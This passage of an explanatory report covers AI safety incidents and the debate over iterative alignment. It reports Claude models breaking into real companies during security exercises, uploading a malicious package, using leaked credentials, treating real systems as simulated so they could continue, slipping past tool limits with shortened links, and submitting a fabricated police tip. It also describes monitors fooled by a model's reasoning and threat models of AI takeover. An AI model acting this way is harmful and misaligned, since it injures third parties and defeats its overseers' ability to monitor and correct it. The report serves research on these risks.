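3. Check the answers against the specification, concentrating on the scenarios with the most disagreement.

Where the models disagreed strongly, their answers violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often as elsewhere. This makes sense if much of the disagreement comes from the specification's wording. Models trained to follow a specification should answer alike when it clearly settles a case, but each has to resolve the conflict in its own way when two principles conflict. Reddy and colleagues used disagreement between copies of a reward model in a similar way.

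The study found principles that contradict each other, wording that allows several interpretations, and guidance too coarse to distinguish better answers from worse ones. A contradiction needs a rule about which principle takes priority, an ambiguous term needs a definition, and coarse guidance needs examples of better and worse answers.

Searching for disagreement saves a lot of reading but misses some faults. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scenarios produce strong disagreement, and that answers violate the specification in 20% of those and in 2% of the rest. A reviewer who reads those 100 finds 20 violations, compared with about four in a random 100. But the other 900 scenarios contain 18 more, almost half of the total. These include cases where every model makes the same mistake, as would have happened if all twelve models had praised the eulogy too warmly.

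Models can also disagree for reasons unrelated to flaws in the specification. The study found that model families systematically prioritize different values, and it suggests that such character traits emerge even when models have similar training objectives. A developer therefore has to read the scenario before concluding that the specification needs revision.

The researchers suggest that developers repeatedly use high-disagreement scenarios to improve their specifications. This could cause the kind of overfitting that occurs when a team writes one rule per failed conversation. With 300,000 scenarios, a developer can set many aside, revise the specification using the rest, and check whether disagreement also falls in the scenarios it set aside. The study tested only the parts of specifications that concern a model's character, but the researchers expect the method to work for safety and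 capabilities if the scenarios start from different topics.

### Break-ins during Anthropic's security tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. This led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access (Fortune, 2026). It found three incidents in which models broke into real organizations' systems. Neither Anthropic nor the affected companies had noticed until that week (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

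The models had been working on exercises in which they break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The instructions didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

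Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that the internet was part of a simulation. It corrected this on September 9, after its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the run and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but continued to attack, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the preceding steps were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue with its task.

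The right revision depends on which explanation is correct. If the models had made an honest mistake, repairing the network settings would have been enough. If a model discounts signs that it is doing harm, it also needs different training, because the same habit could cause trouble elsewhere.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehavior this severe. They had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted systems. The company built one, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30% of runs, and only after writing that the environment was simulated. That was true in this test, so the result doesn't settle how they would act on a real network.

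Another result is better evidence that training can reduce the whole class of behavior. When Anthropic added more alignment exercises to a model's training, biased reasoning also became less common on a test the company had kept out of training. But Anthropic could not find a single cause of the problem in Mythos 5, and it expects its tests to have other gaps.

### How far a search of the logs can be trusted

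Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant logs and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered these runs in August while collecting files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The runs included a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

The company then searched about 481 million logs. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million logs that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

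Finding all four incidents is only modest evidence that the search works. A search that caught half of such incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four. At the usual 5% significance level, the result rules out only detection rates below about 47%. Even this overstates the evidence, because Anthropic knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed the search.

An outside tester, the UK AISI, found related behavior with far fewer runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. By comparison, the three incidents from Anthropic's first search involved six of 141,006 runs. The models, tasks and definitions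 of misconduct differed, so these figures do not show that the model behaved worse for AISI. But a few dozen runs with open internet access can reveal behavior that is extremely rare across a much larger and more varied set.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, covers less severe behavior. In some cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. In others, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and described the real-world impact as minimal.

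It classed most of these actions as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The shortened links fit the nearest unblocked strategy pattern especially well.

The false police tip had a different cause. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, with a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the street who matched the description,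 although the page contained no description.

People would probably agree that inventing a witness in a murder case defeats the purpose of those instructions, even if they disagree about whether the tip counts as "destructive". A ban on submitting any form would have prevented the tip, but it would also have stopped the model from using a search box. A rule against giving false information to real people would fit the purpose better, and it would also cover false reviews and fake job applications, which a ban on submitting police forms would miss.

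The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. This limited the harm, but it also meant the police could not alert anyone to the fault. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model submitted it. The company told the police on October 7, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

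Syzov (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that the October findings came from a review of model activity that began in July. Anthropic also acknowledged that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as web search and computer use. It is changing that training and has turned off live internet access in all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

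### METR's doubts about detection

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that estimates, among other things, how likely its models are to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intent. *Risk Report* (2026), from August, rated this risk as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The post also reports that for eleven months the company failed to notice a gap in one of its classifiers for chemical and biological risks.

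In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

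A finding of low risk is stronger evidence when the methods behind it would probably have detected a high risk. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and a company's methods would produce a "low" result 95% of the time if the risk were low and 80% of the time if it were high. A "low" result would then reduce the reader's estimate only to 17%. If the methods would miss a high risk only 10% of the time, the same result would reduce the estimate to less than 3%.

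Anthropic's tests of whether its new monitors would have caught the break-ins support METR's doubts about monitoring. The monitors that can block an action before it happens did so reliably. But those that read a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's statements that the environment was simulated. Like the human evaluators in Lang and colleagues' model, these monitors judged the run by how it looked, and Mythos 5's account had made it look harmless.

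Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication review. METR has agreed to investigate the break-ins separately, with access to logs and Anthropic's employees, which should provide much stronger evidence about what the company's methods miss.

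Anthropic's reason for thinking the risk low, that the model has limited capabilities, will also weaken as models become more capable. Anthropic lists sudden changes in capability among the limitations of its assessment. If detection does not improve before a more capable model arrives, a future report could reach the same conclusion with less support.

### What brought the faults to light

The time it took to discover these faults had little to do with how serious they were.

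| Fault | What brought it to light | Time until discovery | Main revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Usage data and feedback after launch | About 2 days after the full rollout | Return to the old version, tests for sycophancy, power to block launches over behavior |
| Break-in by an early Opus 4.6 | Collecting logs for METR | About 7 months | Isolated test environments, automatic blocking, new tests and training |
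| False police tip | Review of the company's test logs | 72 days | No live internet in internal tests, changes to training |

Hundreds of millions of users could see the flattery, even if they did not always object. The break-in and the false tip left traces mainly in logs that nobody was reading closely. Few people would consider flattery worse than breaking into a company's computers, but OpenAI discovered the flattery about a hundred times faster than the break-in was discovered. Developers can't count on finding their models' most serious faults first, especially when the models act through software with no person watching.

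Outsiders contributed to several of the discoveries, sometimes without examining Anthropic's models. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review that found the first three break-ins, and the fourth was found during preparation for an investigation by METR. Stress-testing a written policy doesn't require an incident or an outsider, but it works for conflicts that appear in a model's answers to invented questions. Such questions might not have shown what Claude would do after ten hours of failing to complete a security exercise.

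All of the companies' responses included revisions aimed at a wider class of behavior, but there is less evidence that those revisions worked. It is easy to build a test for the known fault and report improvement on it, but that improvement may not extend to the wider class. After Anthropic reported substantial progress on tests in which models resorted to blackmail, researchers explored a wider range of simulated situations. According to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, they found agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabeling a transcript and coaching a person who acted on their behalf.

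Automatic blocking covers more behaviors than a ban on one exploit. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment, as well as unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Developers do not have to predict which website a model might reach, but the classifier would not necessarily stop a false tip in a test where internet access is expected.

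Turning off the live internet during internal tests prevents all such actions in those tests, but it also removes the situation in which the faults appeared. Anthropic's customers still use Claude on real websites, so the company now has to judge its new training from simulated sites, which a model may recognize as simulated, and from whatever it can observe of ordinary use. A drop in recorded incidents while the connection is off would not be evidence that the models have improved.

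## The dispute over whether iteration can align advanced AI

OpenAI noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days and could return users to an older version. AI researchers disagree about whether developers will be able to correct problems this way in systems much more capable than people. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) argues that developers should not count on it.

Wentworth accepts that trying designs and fixing what goes wrong works well in most technical fields. If it also works for AI, he argues, developers will probably fix the problems they see and humanity will probably survive. He concludes that AI is most likely to kill everyone in futures where the loop fails, so researchers should concentrate on those. The loop could fail because capability jumps suddenly or because an AI behaves well only to deceive people, but most of his essay is about simpler failures that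 require neither.

### Problems that nobody sees

Iteration fixes a problem only if somebody sees it. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers a bonus for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. They can earn it by fixing faults or by making the program fail silently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the program has 100 faults, and the developers fix 50 and silence the other 50. Customers are better off, but they still face 50 faults, and because the dashboard shows no errors, nobody has a reason to look for them.

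RLHF creates the same incentive, because it rewards whatever looks good to a person. Wentworth calls it "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods because he expects it to fix some problems and make the rest harder to see. He cites the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. Lang and colleagues' theorem on deceptive inflation later gave this worry a formal basis. Wentworth considers it one of the most likely failures that a company will notice early problems and train its AI until the company no longer notices any.

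People may also not know what to look for. In another of his examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator to power a house. The design works, and that person shares the plans online. The design could easily be turned into a bomb, and the AI would have said so if anyone had asked.

Asking an AI which questions to ask may not help people who can't check the answer. Wentworth describes a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. If one AI warned that the powder would explode and another said that making it was a ritual for seeing distant places, the lord would not know enough to tell which was right.

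Some harms appear too slowly for short tests to detect. Leaded gasoline made engines run more smoothly, but it also made people less intelligent and more aggressive. Wentworth argues that only a large test lasting decades could have revealed this, and that the public sale of leaded gasoline became that test. The example is less clear-cut than he suggests, because people already knew lead was poisonous, and workers died making the additive in the 1920s. Part of the failure was that companies and regulators did not act on the evidence they had.

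Wentworth considers the objection that organizations have always rewarded people for hiding problems, yet humanity has survived. He replies that wiping out the species was hard with 20th-century technology. His argument therefore holds only if at least one hidden problem is catastrophic and stays hidden until it is too late to fix.

### What Christiano concludes about measurable goals

Wentworth's last reason is a passage from Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice "can't be done by trial and error", because nobody can easily measure success. Christiano makes the same distinction between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime. Machine learning widens the gap because it can search through a huge number of strategies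 for improving whatever people can measure.

Christiano expects people to cope for a while by noticing when a proxy goes wrong and improving it. Eventually, improving proxies could become too complex for human reasoning, and people would hand the job to systems that also learn by trial and error from something easy to measure. Police forces might then raise the public's reported sense of security by suppressing complaints. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

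Wentworth concludes that people cannot find out what they want by trial and error. In the comments, he says the probability is "close to 1" that trial and error will fail to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can.

Christiano's conclusion is more limited. He describes what might happen "if we fail to solve intent alignment", meaning if developers don't learn to build AI that tries to do what its operators want. He also writes that people will still need data to improve, but will have to understand how to learn from it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he put the expected loss from AI risk at around 10%, or more if advanced AI came soon, and thought that much better preparation might halve that loss. The passage therefore supports Wentworth's claim that revising proxies is not enough, but it doesn't support his near certainty.

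Another point in Christiano's essay counts more strongly against relying on iteration. Developers who are good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one, so their first clear warning could be a catastrophe.

### Whether partial fixes matter

In a comment on Wentworth's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that "works" and "fails" are the ends of a scale. RLHF partly fixes problems and partly hides them, and the fixes could be enough if alignment is only moderately difficult. In the executive example, the program did lose half its faults. Ngo thinks RLHF will probably help if developers don't overuse it.

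Wentworth replied that the fixes will happen anyway, because customers complain, engineers track bugs, and companies train away the faults they notice. Additional research on RLHF would matter only if this ordinary work fell just short, which he thinks is very unlikely. Ngo disagreed about how rare such cases are, and suggested that early research might make RLHF good enough or might expose its failures soon enough for people to develop something better.

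Ngo also argued that research on near misses could be the best choice even if they were rare. If iteration has a 90% chance of failing regardless, a 5% chance of succeeding with ordinary work, and a 5% chance of succeeding only with extra research on iterative methods, that research could prevent disaster in at most 5% of cases. Research on a completely different approach would do better only if it rescued more than one in 18 of the otherwise hopeless cases. Wentworth expects some other approach to do better, because doing slightly more of what everyone already does is rarely the most effective strategy. Neither offered a way to estimate these numbers.

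Another commenter asked what the alternative to iteration is, since researchers who try to write down exactly what people want will make mistakes and have to revise what they wrote too.

### An estimate of 11 percent

Max Harms's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* considers whether iteration could work under favorable conditions. Harms imagines an AI that is roughly as capable as a thousand brilliant people and almost corrigible. A corrigible AI accepts correction and helps its operators find its faults. In this scenario, specialists study the AI's internal workings, strict security contains it, and a wise and cautious person is in charge. The operators try to make it fully corrigible through careful revision.

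Harms thinks that trying to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail. Where he differs from Wentworth is on whether anyone can know this in advance. He groups Wentworth's reasons into three sources of failure and guesses how likely each is to cause disaster, leaning toward pessimism:

| Source of failure | Chance of disaster | Chance of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
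| A sudden jump in capability | 25% | 75% |
| Deception or hidden problems | 50% | 50% |
| Confusion about the goal, or measuring it badly | 70% | 30% |
| Any of the three | 89% | 11% |

The last row assumes the three sources are independent. With the same guesses, the chance of success could be as high as 30% if the sources tended to occur together, or as low as zero if they tended to occur separately. A fourth independent source with a 50% chance of disaster would halve the 11%. Harms describes the calculation as thinking out loud, and it mainly shows that someone can take all of Wentworth's reasons seriously without reaching certainty.

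He is hopeful largely because he expects a nearly corrigible AI to search its own mind for schemes and report them. Wentworth replies that training can reward an AI for producing text that sounds like such a search, but cannot directly reward the search itself. He adds that both people and current models often settle on an answer and then make up an account of how they reached it.

Harms compares testing an AI's values to finding out whether a student understands algebra. A few correct answers prove little, since the student may have cheated or learned shortcuts. But a teacher can check for devices, leave the room, set harder problems and ask for essays. Each test provides some evidence, even if doubt remains. He accepts that testing an AI is harder, especially if it knows people are watching, but he thinks careful tests and crude checks of its internal workings would still reveal something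 about its values.

Wentworth considers this way of thinking the central mistake. When people can't observe something directly, they measure something easier that they believe is related. He argues that they usually misunderstand the relation so badly that the measurement is as likely to mislead them as to help, and that they would do better to ignore it. Harms points out that many fields seem to make progress despite such problems. Wentworth answers that fields mostly progress where something else corrects them, such as customers who can recognize a bad product, and that other fields stagnate or only appear to progress.

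Experiments where the right answer was known suggest that Wentworth's rule is too strong. Shoppers' first ratings of a chatbot were as uninformative as he would predict, but people's ratings of robot videos were a fairly good guide on table-top tasks. Researchers can sometimes find out whether an indirect measurement is useful by testing it where they already know the truth. This is much harder for an AI's values, because nobody has a reliable answer to compare with.

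### The first attempt that has to succeed

Yudkowsky argues that people have to align a dangerously capable AI on the first "critical" try, because they could not recover from a failure. Christiano agrees, but he still expects researchers to learn a lot about alignment from earlier experiments and failures with weaker systems. He thinks the bigger problem is institutional, because nothing forces a developer to solve alignment before building the next system.

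There may be no single critical moment. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Christiano described a society that has handed its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. If people later wanted to reverse this, they would have few other options, and the AI systems could stop them.

A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested that the real constraint is how many rounds of revision people get before an irreversible catastrophe, and Wentworth agreed. A sudden jump in capability might allow no rounds. Gradual progress allows more, but there is still a deadline, and the problem changes as the systems improve. If each round had an independent 20% chance of solving alignment, three rounds would succeed about half the time and ten rounds about 89%. But extra rounds don't help if nobody can see the remaining fault, because the chance per round is then zero.

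Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls a situation a "dangerous input" if an AI could successfully go rogue in it. Developers can safely test an AI only in situations where it could not successfully go rogue, so they have to infer how it would behave on dangerous inputs. The reviewers of the age program made a similar inference when they tried only birth dates since 1970. The inference is riskier when an AI can tell the two kinds of situation apart. Christiano said in his November 2026 Hinton Lectures that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants (reported in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

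### The case for gradual deployment

Developers who release increasingly capable systems argue that they learn from each release how to make the next one safe. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a single, discontinuous step, according to a passage quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, so it treated weak systems with great caution and initially withheld GPT-2, its 2019 language model. It now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* adds that gradual releases give society time to adapt, and concludes that in a world where progress is continuous, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

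OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways the company's tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring of entire runs before restoring limited access. This is good evidence that real use exposes faults that tests miss, and that a company can stop to fix them. It is weaker evidence about more capable systems, because these failures were visible and OpenAI could still switch the model off.

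Critics dispute both the premise and who should have to prove it. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that its statement favors releasing a model unless there is overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky cofounded, published *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. The response argues that OpenAI's plan rests on unproven assumptions and that the company should have to prove them.

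MIRI also questions the word "continuous", which forecasters typically use for progress that follows past trends. Such progress can still be very fast. A capability that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year without any sudden jump. A company that needs a year to find and repair a serious fault would then be repairing a system it had long since replaced. Gradual deployment therefore depends on the earlier condition that review must keep pace with change.

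OpenAI's support for gradual deployment is conditional. In an earlier plan, the company wrote that it would significantly change its approach if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. The harms it listed were empowering malicious people, disrupting society and speeding up an unsafe race.

### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Success with current models has not settled the dispute. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seemed "pretty well aligned", but that he remained very worried about future ones. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025) sets out MIRI's more pessimistic view that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

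Christiano, who has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, has become much more alarmed. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that in his November 2026 lectures he called an AI takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. His earlier figure of 10% is not directly comparable, because it was an overall estimate of expected loss and did not assume development at full speed. In an interview the same month, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

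According to the interview summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. His view lies between those of OpenAI and Wentworth, since he thinks revision works for now but may stop working soon.

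Christiano proposed that developers slow down now until they can reliably slow down later, because their "brakes" may already be inadequate. By slowing down, he means not training larger and smarter models while safeguards improve. In the interview, he gave poor security as one reason for concern, since thieves could steal a dangerous system that its developer had decided not to release. Someone who believes in iteration could also support this proposal, because a revision loop is of little use if nobody can pause the system long enough to revise it.

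### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts, and researchers could measure them at least in current systems:

| Disagreement | A test that would help |
|---|---|
| Does training on approval hide more problems than it fixes? | Plant faults that evaluators can't see, then count visible and hidden faults before and after training |
| Can indirect tests reveal an AI's aims? | Train models with secret aims and see whether testers who don't know them can find them |
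| Do lessons from one model apply to the next? | Predict a new model's behavior from its predecessor's, then compare |
| Can review keep pace with change? | Compare the time needed to find and repair serious faults with the time between large gains in capability |

Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes training a system on a large collection of experiments on another model. The system would help people ask questions like these, such as whether that model has an objective it wouldn't admit to, or whether its written reasoning actually determines its answers. It would turn each question into a testable criterion and produce data that meets it. The proposal addresses Wentworth's complaint about indirect measurement because it aims for answers that people can justifiably trust. But it is still a plan, and the experiments would have to include the kinds of deception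 that matter.

Poor results on these tests would be strong evidence against relying on iteration, but good results would be weaker evidence for it, because they would come from systems that people can still correct. Wentworth could accept the good results and still expect a more capable AI to behave differently once it could resist correction. The only direct test of that is to build such an AI and give it the opportunity to resist, and everyone in the dispute wants that to go right the first time.

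Until then, people have to decide how to act without the measurement. If a model's safety tests are inconclusive, a company will release it if it requires proof of danger to hold a model back, but not if it requires proof of safety to release one. Two companies could agree on every fact and on the probability of disaster and still disagree about how bad a year's delay would be, how much risk one company may impose on everyone else, and whether a rival would go ahead anyway. Christiano identified the last of these as a central problem, because a developer that expects others to continue has a reason to continue despite its own doubts. An agreement that lets developers verify that their rivals have also stopped might resolve this, but more tests of the model would not.
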